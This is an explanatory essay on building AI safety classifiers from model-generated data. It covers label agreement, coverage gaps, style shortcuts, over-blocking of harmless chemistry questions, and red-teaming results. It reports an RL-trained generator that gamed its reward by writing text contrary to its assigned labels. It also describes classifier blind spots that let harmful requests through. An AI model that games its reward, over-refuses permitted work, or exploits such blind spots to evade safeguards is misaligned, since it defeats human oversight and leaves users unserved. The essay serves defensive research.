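Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare harm labels from models with harm labels from people. Simple percentages mislead when harmful texts are rare, because two labellers who nearly always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa,

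$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label 1,050 language model answers according to whether each complied with a malicious request. The two agreed on 92.6% of them. One marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103, so they would agree on 77.9% by chance alone, which gives a kappa of about 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, agreed with each person at least as closely as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 for one and 0.67 for the other.

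Two smaller comparisons, in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) and *Chain of Risk* (2026), also found that models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) used the hardest material. Six university students relabeled the prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, on which a set of trained classifiers was most uncertain.

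| Study | What the labellers judged | Kappa among people | Model or existing labels against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 1,050 answers | 0.66 | Kappa 0.83 and 0.67 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 30 answers, each against one rule | 0.76 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Final answers, from a sample of 80 items | 0.68 | Kappa 0.74 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 1,275 difficult prompts | 0.55 | 72.5% of prompts keep their existing label |

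Relabelling changed 15.2% of the difficult prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Most of the disagreement was over prompts written to disguise their purpose, which Ferrao and colleagues think fool automated labellers more than people. But the kappa among the students was only 0.55, so it is hard to know how many of the changes were corrections. Training a classifier on the new labels instead of the old ones raised its average F1 score slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811.

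Agreement also depends on the subject. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, GPT-4o's kappa with human labellers was 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model with two experts on harm in mental-health conversations. They agreed on 78% to 87% of the items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Models disagree with one another as well. Kappa between pairs of automated safety judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three models to relabel a collection of safety data. All three agreed on the label and the type of harm for 20,133 samples, and people settled the other 12,327, about 38% of the total. People reviewed only the disputed samples, so any mistake all three models made stayed in the data.

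Overall, a model's harm labels seem about as close to a typical person's as another person's would be. But the two aren't interchangeable as sources of training data, because the pattern of mistakes matters as well as the number. If three people each mislabel 10% of texts, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a generator that misreads the same tenth of a policy every time. Human mistakes are rarely fully independent, though, and six students on the same course may well share some.

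These studies also test models as judges of finished text, whereas label by construction relies on a model to write text that fits a label. Mishra and colleagues found that the prompt's label matched the answer's label for only 50.5% of 41,944 answers from seven models. Most of the mismatches were safe answers to prompts labelled malicious, often because the model refused. Some prompt labels also marked attempts to hijack a model's instructions rather than requests for harmful content. A helpful-only generator refuses far less, and Anthropic filters out the remaining refusals, so the mismatch in Anthropic's data should be much smaller.

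### The case for written rules

Anthropic's method addresses much of this well, because people write the constitution and anyone on the team can read it and argue about it. With human labels alone, the working policy is spread across thousands of separate judgements, some of which contradict each other. A constitution can also be more exact than a model's general safety training. For example, the chemical-weapons rules deliberately class bomb-making and phishing as harmless, a distinction that a model trained to avoid all dangerous subjects would be unlikely to make unprompted.

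The team can also amend the rules. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found subjects that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the harmless list, generated new data and retrained, which reduced false positives. Changing the rules fixes one consistent misreading more easily than the varied mistakes of dozens of labellers. In the advertising example, a single new line forbidding reviews by invented customers could fix the error.

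He and colleagues tested whether better wording reduces disagreement. They had a panel of models judge whether 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, complied with a set of rules. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the panel's verdicts more consistent, and so did instructions on how to interpret the rules, modelled on the principles judges use to interpret statutes.

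Still, someone has to notice a misreading before anyone can amend the rule. Mistaken blocks get noticed because users complain and the block rate rises, and Sharma and colleagues repaired these errors by adding harmless categories. But a harmful answer that gets through attracts no complaint. Agreement within a panel of models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models could misread the rule in the same way. And if models apply a rule more leniently when it is one of many, lengthening the constitution to clarify one category could loosen another.

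### Reading the policy at the time of use

A developer can also skip the generated examples and have the classifier read the policy itself. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that do this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Policy changes take effect immediately, without new data or retraining.

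OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its labels are correct for all of them. The larger model got all the labels right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. An internal OpenAI model for the same task reached 52.2%. These low figures partly reflect the strict scoring. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all five right about 47% of the time.

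This approach replaces the generator's interpretation of the policy with the classifier's own. The developer can at least inspect that interpretation, since the classifier writes out its reasoning. However, OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including versions of the policy that differ from the one the user supplied.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, particularly on complex risks. Mazza and Levi found something similar with only 1,000 generated examples per rule, after using the debate to check the labels. Their fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model was 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on human-curated tests of four narrow rules.

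Reading the policy for each text also takes time and compute, so OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to its internal policy-reading model. Content the classifiers miss never reaches that model.

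## Harmful and harmless content the generator does not write

Even if a generator interprets every rule as intended and labels its text correctly, it may write almost nothing about some of the things people ask chatbots about. Because of this coverage gap, the classifier may never have seen some kinds of harmful or harmless requests.

### What training leaves open

Suppose we sort texts into kinds, numbered $k$. If $q_k$ is the share of training examples that belong to kind $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the classifier's average loss on that kind, training tries to minimise

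$$\sum_k q_k\,\ell_k$$

In deployment, the kinds occur in different shares, $r_k$, so the average loss is $\sum_k r_k\,\ell_k$. If $q_k$ is close to zero, the classifier can do very badly on kind $k$ with almost no increase in training loss, no matter how large $r_k$ is.

The classifier still scores kinds of text that the generator doesn't write. The score depends on what the starting model learned in its general training and on how well the classifier generalizes from other kinds of text. Suppose someone asks how to tan a rabbit skin with alum. Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution has no entry for leather, but it has harmless entries for soap, glue and dyes, and a classifier trained on those will probably let the question through. A gap in the training data therefore doesn't always cause an error, but errors become likely where the nearest training examples have the opposite label.

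### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps come from the constitution. If its writers forget a dangerous subject, the generator gets no instruction to write about it.

Even when the rules include a category, the synthetic data may cover little of it if the generator keeps writing similar examples. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which repeating one fixed prompt produced the least varied data and, on several tasks, the worst classifiers. Researchers got more variety by having the model list topics first and then write an example for each. The entries in a constitution serve a similar purpose to these topics.

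Within an entry, the generator still decides what to write. If it produces some kind of text with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $N$ texts include none of it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a generator writes a certain kind of text once in a million attempts, a sample of 100,000 texts has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Doubling the sample lowers this to 82%, and a developer would need about three million texts for a 95% chance of at least one example. If the generator never writes that kind of text, generating more texts will not produce an example.

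Refusals also leave gaps, which are concentrated in certain subjects. *ToxiLab* (2024) compares open models from several developers as writers of harmful text, using prompts alone. Two versions of LLaMA 2 gave valid political examples in at least 65% and 85% of attempts, but valid hate speech in at most 10%. Bloom had nearly the same weakness, and Gemma refused to write any hate speech. Mistral gave valid examples in at least 85% of attempts on both subjects. Adding a second generator therefore helps only if it writes what the first one leaves out, and several of these models had the same gap in hate speech.

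Even the better open models often produced repetitive or formulaic text, and their harmful statements tended to be blunt. These models are old now, and a helpful-only model refuses much less. But filtering the remaining refusals out of Anthropic's data doesn't replace the missing answers. Unless the developer requests those answers again, the subjects the generator refuses most often end up with the fewest examples.

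The ToxiLab team also fine-tuned Mistral on hate speech, violence and sexual content, used it to generate examples, and trained a small classifier on them. As they trained the generator for longer, the classifier's F1 score on hate speech rose from 0.586 to 0.672. Its score on self-harm, which wasn't in the generator's training mix, fell from 0.593 to 0.541, though chance could explain part of this small drop. When the team added harmful examples written by a GPT model to the mix, the self-harm score rose to 0.788, presumably because these examples contained material the others lacked. Political content was also missing from the original mix, yet the score there rose slightly, so some of what the classifier learned did apply to a category missing from the mix.

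A generator also can't write an expert answer on a subject it barely knows. Anthropic's 2026 system guards a more capable model than the Claude 3.5 models that wrote the early training data. If Anthropic kept using those older models to generate training data, the newer model could give harmful answers more expert than any in that data. The classifier would probably still recognise most of them by their subject.

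Language coverage is easier to check. Astroware's early tests, described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, showed a much higher miss rate on translated harmful prompts than on English ones. The team first translated only the harmful examples. The resulting classifier labeled the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty, because its training data contained no harmless Chinese text. The team then translated the harmless examples too.

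Translation worked worst in the languages that already had the least text. The translating models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful texts in a language, and more in languages with little training text. Over 27% of one model's Yoruba output degenerated into repeated words. A model that checked whether translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations, although manual review and another automatic check found them accurate. Astroware turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which kept the examples but left those languages with less quality control.

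Generated text is often cleaner than what people type. Astroware found that models usually wrote longer prompts than requested, so it had to take special care to keep short, fragmentary messages in the data. Without them, a classifier would be trained on few examples resembling a harmful request of four misspelled words.

### Machine-written and human-written tests

If these gaps matter, classifiers should do worse on text from people than on text from models. Nadăs and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a classifier trained on 3,000 film-review sentences labelled by people judged sentiment correctly 88% of the time, while one trained on 6,000 sentences written by GPT-3 reached 76%. The comparison somewhat favours the human data, because the test sentences came from the same collection. GPT-3 is also far behind current generators.

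Machlovi and colleagues measured a lower F1 score on ten merged datasets of human posts than on model-written hate speech, partly because of questionable labels. They also ran HateCheck, an older, hand-written set of tests of the same kind as the model-written GPT HateCheck. Llama Guard scored 0.84 and OpenAI's service 0.80 on HateCheck, against an average of 0.92 on GPT HateCheck. This closer comparison still shows a gap, though a smaller one.

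The team thinks the classifiers are probably overfitted to text from language models, meaning that they have learned its predictable grammar too closely. It didn't test this, and some of the evidence counts against it. Meta trained Llama Guard on data it collected and annotated, so generated text is an odd explanation for that classifier's failures. Both classifiers also scored only 0.56 on OffensiveLang, a set of implied insults that the team also counts as synthetic.

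Training on human text didn't close the gap either. The team fine-tuned its own classifier, SafePhi, on about 237,000 posts that people had labelled. It scored 0.89 on held-out posts from the same ten datasets, but only 0.53 on hate speech and 0.52 on offensive language in another collection of tweets. Any single training set, whether written by people or by a model, can leave out much of what appears elsewhere.

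The model-written tests may be easy. When Machlovi and colleagues fine-tuned SafePhi on a tenth of GPT HateCheck, it matched the other two classifiers on the remaining nine tenths. A small sample was apparently enough to learn most of the set, which would make sense if the tests were repetitive. Explicit insults are also easier to detect than implied ones, which people often use.

### Thin coverage of harmless content

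Missing harmless examples can raise the miss rate as well as the false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers without the data generated from the harmless half of the constitution, keeping only the contractors' pool of harmless text. Restoring the generated harmless data improved robustness by over 40%. Without it, the classifiers presumably gave many harmless questions high scores, so the team had to raise the threshold to keep false positives within limits, which let more attacks through.

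The researchers then removed the constitution's three groups of harmless categories one at a time, and each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. So even everyday entries such as film reviews help a chemical-weapons classifier, although the contractors' pool already contained ordinary text.

The finished chemical-weapons classifiers made few mistakes on ordinary traffic but many on advanced chemistry.

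| Content tested | What the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than Claude refused by itself |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% in addition to Claude's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

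The first two rows come from real conversations, so a few of the blocks may have been correct. A model chose the WildChat conversations because they were about chemistry, without checking that they were harmless. The exam questions are a cleaner test of false positives, and the classifiers wrongly blocked about one in four of the graduate-level ones.

Sharma and colleagues attribute this to limited capability, since a small classifier may lack the chemistry knowledge needed to tell an advanced harmless question from a dangerous one. In support, they tested classifiers of several sizes and found that larger ones generally blocked fewer of the MMLU and GPQA questions. However, they set each classifier to catch 20% of attacks, far fewer than a deployed system should, and the trend might be weaker at a stricter setting.

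Thin coverage of advanced harmless chemistry could produce the same result. Most of the roughly forty chemistry entries on the harmless list concern household products, food, industry or school lessons. A few are more technical, such as chromatography and nanomaterials, but none covers university-level organic synthesis. The harmful list does include chemical synthesis and purification, so the closest training examples to a graduate question about making a complicated molecule may be mostly harmful ones.

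The size experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a larger model should do better under either one. It knows more chemistry and also generalises better from school to graduate chemistry. The thresholds are another complication, because the team chose them using WildChat and OR-Bench, a set of prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly. Neither tests graduate science, so blocking GPQA questions had little effect on the choice.

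A developer could tell the explanations apart by keeping the classifier's size fixed, adding categories for advanced harmless chemistry to its training data, and testing the retrained classifier on new graduate-level questions. If false positives fell sharply, gaps in the training data were at least part of the problem. The answer matters because a larger classifier uses more compute on every request, while new training data is mostly a one-time expense.

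Adding harmless graduate chemistry examples to the training data might reduce false positives but also let more harmful answers through, because the examples would lie close to the harmful categories. Sharma and colleagues left harmless red-teaming examples out of this system because they were too close to those categories.

### More data, more variants or a larger classifier

In their main scaling experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that more training data, more transformations and a larger classifier each generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

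In the data experiment, fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Haiku on larger subsets of the training set improved the classifier substantially. More data from the same generator widens coverage, but only slowly for content it rarely writes, as the formula above shows. Some of the gain probably came from more examples of common kinds of text, which make the classifier's scores on that text more reliable.

The transformations experiment used only a quarter of the training tokens. Translation widens coverage by adding languages, and rewriting texts in the style of known jailbreaks widens it by adding forms of attack. Paraphrasing mostly varies what is already there. If a developer makes 100 variants of each of 100,000 texts, the training set grows to ten million texts, but $N$ in the formula is still 100,000, and any subject missing from the originals is still missing.

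A larger classifier can better handle content missing from its training data. Researchers trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same data. The larger ones caught more attacks, and their performance on prompts dropped less when the attacks used unfamiliar techniques. A larger classifier is therefore the natural choice for a developer that has enough compute and doesn't know what its data is missing.

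However, these experiments provide little evidence about gaps in subject matter, because the attacks all targeted ten chosen questions about chemical weapons. A classifier could improve steadily on those questions while still missing attacks aimed at others.

### Finer lists of categories

HaloGuard's developers use a long list of subcategories to try to prevent gaps in the generated data. They argue that a generator given a broad instruction falls back on a few typical examples, while narrow instructions force it to cover a wider range. They also vary the examples in each subcategory by the form of the request, the level of detail and the layout of the text.

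A list with more subcategories has fewer examples for each one. HaloGuard's corpus has an average of about 160 English records per subcategory, counting rewritten versions, and about six in each other language. The developers set a target number for each subcategory and sample those with few records more often. This gives the repeated texts more weight in training but adds no new examples.

Even a long list contains only what its writers thought of. HaloGuard has a catch-all category for harm that fits nowhere else, though the content in it is again up to the generator. HaloGuard did well against larger classifiers on public tests, but it also differs from them in its starting model and other training data, so the results don't show how much the finer list contributed.

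### Generators that look for the classifier's mistakes

A developer can find the classifier's gaps by training the generator to write texts that the classifier gets wrong. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a paper from Apple, tests this method on a classifier of only 300 million parameters.

One team first trained the classifier on public safety datasets and calculated its loss on each example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors or outliers, and from the rest kept those with above-average loss, which they considered hard but learnable. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on these examples, used it to generate 10,000 more, and trained the classifier again on the new text.

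The F1 score improved on three of four tests, for instance from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard. On ToxicChat it fell from 0.686 to 0.572, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds while F1 depends on the one in use, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier had apparently become better at ranking texts by harm, but its threshold no longer suited its scores. A developer could fix this by choosing a new threshold.

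Throwing out the hardest fifth of examples may remove some that would fill a gap, because a rare but correctly labelled kind of harmful text can have as high a loss as mislabelled text.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for each text with the classifier's loss on it, so harder texts earned more. Suppose the generator has to write a harmful text, and the classifier gives the result a probability $p$ of being harmful. The loss is $-\ln p$. An obviously harmful text that scores 0.9 earns about 0.1, and a subtle one that scores 0.3 earns about 1.2. But a harmless text that scores 0.02 earns about 3.9, because it is labelled harmful and the classifier correctly scores it as harmless.

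The generator exploited this loophole by writing unsafe text where it should have written safe text, and the reverse, so the extra training brought little gain. With less restrictive training methods, it quickly collapsed into repetitive output. An independent check of the labels would remove the loophole, but any check rejects some good examples, and borderline texts are the hardest to judge.

Even when a generator of this kind works well, it produces examples similar to those it starts from. The Apple team's hard examples came from existing datasets, so the method concentrates on weaknesses that show up in those datasets and is less likely to find a subject missing from all of them.

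### Real examples

Real messages can add subjects and phrasing missing from both the rules and the generated data, and even a small number can help a lot. In the experiments that Nadăs and colleagues review, adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones improved classifiers by 3 to 26 percentage points, while adding generated data to 1,000 real examples improved them by less than 5. Variety in the generated text also mattered less when researchers mixed in real data, which already supplied some variety.

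In Anthropic's mixture, the contractors' pool adds human variety to the harmless examples, but the harmful examples in the original recipe come almost entirely from models. Real harmful requests about chemical weapons are scarce, and a developer has good reasons not to ask contractors to write detailed answers to them. Successful attacks by people can add new harmful examples later.

Astroware collected prompts from real conversations and public datasets, mainly as patterns for its generator to imitate. These prompts included 5,082 records from the training portion of ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' messages to a chatbot. Both HaloGuard classifiers still did worst on the ToxicChat test, with F1 scores of 83.5 and 84.5 out of 100, though they beat every rival the company tested. Astroware attributes the low scores to the overlap between harmless phrasing and abuse in those conversations.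 ToxicChat's labels also follow a different policy from HaloGuard's, so more examples of how people write might not have raised the scores much.

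## The generator's writing style as a false sign of harm

A classifier trained mostly on generated examples may learn to recognise who wrote a text instead of whether it is harmful, so adding more human writing to the training data could also help. Language models have habits of wording and form, such as consistent grammar, complete sentences and favourite openings. A habit that marks text as the work of a particular model is called a generator fingerprint. If the fingerprint appears more often under one label than the other, the classifier can use it as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label but has no lasting link to harm.

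The generator may write harmful and harmless text in different styles, for instance by making harmful requests formal and detailed and harmless ones short and chatty. Its style can also correlate with the harmful label when a model writes the harmful text and people write much of the harmless text. This is partly true of Anthropic's training data, since contractors supply harmless text and models write nearly all the harmful text.

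### How a style can outweigh the content

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and the classifier can use only two features. One is a formal tone, which matches the label 90% of the time: 90% of the harmful texts have it and 10% of the harmless ones do. The other is a feature of the content, such as a request for exact quantities, which matches the label 80% of the time. The two features are independent once the label is known. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a text is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

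$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \pm\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \pm \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \pm 2.20 \pm 1.39$$

Each term is positive when its feature points to harm and negative when it doesn't. This gives four possible scores.

| Tone | Content | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Suspicious | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| Formal | Innocent | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Informal | Suspicious | −0.81 | 0.31 |
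| Informal | Innocent | −3.58 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks every formal text and passes every informal one. The content changes the score, but never enough to cross the threshold. On a test set from the same generator, the classifier is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose all the system's users write informally. Every message then falls in the bottom two rows of the table, and the classifier lets them all through, harmful or not. Its miss rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0%, so users have no reason to complain.

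If the developer makes the tone equally common under both labels, its weight becomes ln 1, which is zero. The classifier then relies on content alone and is right 80% of the time on both generated and human text. Its accuracy on the synthetic test falls from 90% to 80%, so a developer who judges by that test would keep the original classifier, which misses every harmful message from real users.

Lowering the threshold can partly fix the problem. At 0.3, the unbalanced classifier blocks informal texts with suspicious content, so it catches 80% of the harmful human messages but also blocks 20% of the harmless ones. A developer with only harmless human messages to test on would see only the false positives rise from 0% to 20%, and would have good reason not to lower the threshold.

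Strong evidence in the content also limits the errors that tone causes. A content feature that matched the label 99% of the time would have a weight of ln 99, or 4.60, and would outweigh the tone. A classifier that relies on tone can therefore still catch blatant requests while missing ambiguous ones.

### When only one label includes human text

Adding generated harmless text doesn't fully solve the problem if people wrote none of the harmful examples. Suppose a model wrote all the harmful texts and half of the harmless ones, and people wrote the other half. Machine authorship is then only weak evidence of harm, with a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, but human authorship is perfect evidence of harmlessness because people wrote none of the harmful texts in the training set.

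A few human-written harmful examples wouldn't change this much. If people wrote 1% of the harmful texts, the weight of human authorship would be ln(0.01/0.5), or −3.91, which still outweighs the 80% content feature. People would have to write more than one in eight of the harmful examples before that feature could outweigh authorship. Real classifiers use many content features at once, so the share of human-written examples they need may be much smaller, but human authorship would still count as evidence that a text is harmless.

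An input classifier reads what people write, so it misses more harmful messages if it learns to treat human style as harmless. An output classifier reads the guarded model's answers. If the generator belongs to the same model family, harmless answers may share the style of the harmful training examples, and a classifier that treats that style as a sign of harm would mostly produce false positives. The developer would notice these quickly, and including generated harmless answers in the training data would prevent many of them.

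### A second reading of Anthropic's ablation

The generator's writing style may also explain the loss of robustness that Sharma and colleagues measured in an ablation that removed the generated harmless data. Without that data, all the harmful text came from the generator and all the harmless text from the fixed pool.

Sharma and colleagues don't specify in their text whether the gain of over 40% from the generated data is relative or in percentage points, but it is large either way. If the classifier caught 50% of attacks without the data, a 40% relative gain would bring it to 70%, while a 40-point gain would bring it to 90%.

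Their explanation is that the data helps the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds. A loss would also be expected if the classifier learned to tell machine text from human text. Without generated harmless text in training, it could learn that the generator's style means harm, and would then give high scores to harmless text from any model with a similar style. The team set the full system's thresholds on WildChat, which has prompts written by people, and OR-Bench, which has prompts written by a language model. If the team used the same sets in the ablation, high scores on OR-Bench would have raised the threshold, and the classifier would have caught fewer attacks.

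Another of their experiments favours their own explanation, because the classifiers also got worse when the team removed just one of the three groups of harmless categories. In each case the other two groups still supplied generated harmless text, so machine authorship was no longer a reliable sign of harm, and the loss must have come mainly from the missing subjects. The loss was larger when all three groups were removed, and missing subjects may not explain all of it.

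A developer could separate the two explanations by varying the subjects and the style independently.

| Harmless training data | New subjects | Generator's style |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool alone | No | No |
| Pool, plus the generator's paraphrases of it | No | Yes |
| Pool, plus human-written texts on the constitution's harmless subjects | Yes | No |
| Pool, plus generated texts on those subjects | Yes | Yes |

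Sharma and colleagues ran only the conditions in the first and last rows. If paraphrasing the pool recovers most of the loss, the classifier was relying on style. If human-written texts on the new subjects recover it, the loss came from the missing subjects. The paraphrasing experiment would take little extra work, since Anthropic's pipeline already includes a paraphrasing step. The other experiment would require paying people to write about soap, counterfeit money and several dozen other subjects.

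For the comparison to be clean, people must also have written the pool, which isn't certain. A model may have written some of its outputs, in which case style separated the two labels less sharply to begin with.

Other results from Anthropic are evidence against heavy reliance on the generator's style. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which people were paid to attack the prototype. About 14% of these prompts succeeded against Claude with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. An input classifier that treated human writing as harmless could not have produced the drop to 2%.

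However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it blocked much human writing of every kind. The improved classifiers are better evidence because they let fewer of the same attacks through while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. But the attackers had not been trying to beat them, and some participants used language models to help write their attacks. Nobody compared the attacks' scores with those of the same requests in the generator's style, which would reveal a milder shortcut.

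### Putting the same style under both labels

Astroware considered the risk of shortcut learning when it designed the training data for its classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes generated prompts as too clean, with uniform grammar and overly explicit requests, and warns that a classifier may learn these traits instead of the policy. Astroware calls this a known weakness but doesn't measure it.

Astroware's remedy starts with existing prompts, called style anchors. For each new example, the system retrieves an anchor on a related topic, and the generator copies its length, tone and surface vocabulary. The sources of anchors and difficult harmless examples total about 161,000 records. Astroware limits how often the large sources appear so that no single collection dominates the style. A model then rewrites some of the generated prompts to sound more human.

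Not all of the anchors come from people, though. The largest source is WildGuard, with 49,550 records, and language models wrote much of that collection. Imitating it could replace one generator's writing style with another's.

The way Astroware uses the anchors matters more than the anchors themselves. In a single call, the generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin that imitate the same anchor prompt and share a topic and vocabulary, but differ in intent. A harmful prompt about arson might mention accelerants and ignition points, and its twin might ask how fire investigators recognise them. Because both texts come from the same model and imitate the same anchor, stylistic habits should appear equally often under both labels. In the worked example, this would reduce the classifier's weight on tone to zero.

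The twins also address a shortcut based on vocabulary, since a classifier can learn to block the word "malware" if every training text that mentions it is harmful. Astroware's build fails if any harmful subcategory lacks a harmless counterpart. The source pool contains 155,769 harmless twins. When the company disguises a harmful prompt, for example as fiction, or changes its format, it does the same to harmless prompts, so the classifier can't treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

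Pairing can introduce new differences, however. Each harmless counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or clinical, and its specification lists four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar references. If the generator includes these in the prompts, the classifier could learn to treat citations as a sign of harmlessness. It might then give too low a harm score to a harmful request written in the same scholarly tone.

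Astroware's quality checks may have a similar side effect. They remove refusals and near-empty prompts, compare each text with its label, and look for harmless examples that include dangerous instructions. A model also rewrites prompts that have drifted from their specification. These steps fix many of the wrong labels that unchecked generation leaves. But they matter most for harmless text close to a harmful subject. If the rewriting model works mainly on that text, its writing habits will appear mostly under the harmless label.

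### What HaloGuard's scores can show

Astroware tested classifiers with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters on seven public sets of prompts. Their average F1 scores were 90.9 and 92.1 out of 100, against 87 for the best of the eight rival classifiers. For each test, the table compares the larger classifier with the best rival and gives the number of records in Astroware's sources that come from the same collection as the test.

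| Test | HaloGuard 4B | Best rival | Difference | Records from the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 84.5 | 75.6 | +8.9 | 5,082 |
| WildGuard | 96.2 | 88.9 | +7.3 | 49,550 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.4 | 81.0 | +6.4 | None listed |
| Aegis 2.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 | +2.4 | 30,006 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | None listed |
| HarmBench | 99.2 | 100.0 | −0.8 | None listed |
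| Aegis | 88.0 | 91.4 | −3.4 | 2,576 |

HaloGuard's two largest gains are on collections that also supplied training data. Astroware used only their training portions, not the test prompts, but prompts from the same collection tend to share a style, so some of the advantage may come from imitating the tests' style. The evidence is mixed. HaloGuard also did well on OpenAI's set, which isn't among the listed sources, and it scored below five of its eight rivals on Aegis, which is a listed source. The rival model WildGuard also trained on the WildGuard collection and still scored only 88.9 there.

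All these scores come from the full recipe, so they don't separate the effect of the anchors and twins from the effects of the constitution, the starting model or the amount of data. Training a version without the twins, on the same number of records, would give a direct estimate of how much the twins help.

Astroware gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for the larger classifier. One is a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, and the other is 3.5% and 9.6%. The smaller classifier's reported false-positive rate is 4.3% and its miss rate is 9.5%, so the larger one either catches more harmful prompts or blocks fewer harmless ones, depending on which pair is right.

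Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its classifiers' apparent errors against its own constitution. It judged that 77% of the misses were mistakes in the tests' labels, including the harmful label on a request for a plan for world domination. It attributed only 3% of the false positives to label mistakes, so nearly all of them were harmless prompts that HaloGuard wrongly blocked, the kind of error that the twins were meant to prevent. Astroware judged its own classifiers by its own rules, so another reviewer might count fewer of the misses as label mistakes.

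### A shortcut that Astroware could see

An early HaloGuard classifier flagged a Chinese remark about nice weather because it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, much like tone in the worked example. Such script had appeared only in the harmful training examples. Translating the harmless prompts as well was supposed to correct this imbalance.

Astroware calls the fix partial because its classifiers still block many harmless prompts in some languages. The table gives the false-positive rates from Astroware's multilingual test, the share of harmful examples in each group's training data, and the model family that translated that data.

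| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Harmful share of training data | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 45.4% | None |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% | 26.7% | Grok |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 25.4% | Qwen |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9% | 17.8% | 27.7% | GPT-OSS |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 30.1% | Grok |
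| Indian languages and Nepali | 68.5% | 60.7% | 28.7% | Qwen |

Script alone can't explain these results. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the languages in Arabic script do about as well as English, while four of the six Southeast Asian languages (Vietnamese, Indonesian, Tagalog and Malay) use the Latin alphabet. Astroware compares every group with an English rate of 4.3% from its public tests, which makes them all look much worse than English. The table's own English figure is a fairer comparison if it comes from the same test as the other groups' figures, as it appears to.

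Astroware attributes the poor results in the two worst groups to thin coverage of harmful text. But the three other translated groups have even smaller shares of harmful text, and too few harmful examples should normally make a classifier too lenient. The choice of translating model doesn't explain the pattern either, because Qwen and Grok each translated one group that did well and one that did badly. Other possible causes are poor translations in particular languages and the starting model's weaker ability in those languages.

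Script is an easy shortcut to investigate because anyone can see which script a text uses. The generator's preference for certain sentence lengths or connecting words could affect the scores in the same way without causing a mistake as obvious as flagging a remark about the weather.

### Making generated text harder to recognise

A developer can try to remove the fingerprint instead of balancing it. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a method that JPMorgan, where all three work, tried on two internal services. One was a search engine for financial reports, which needed protection from prompt injection (attempts to override the system's instructions). The other was a customer-service chatbot that had to recognise off-topic questions.

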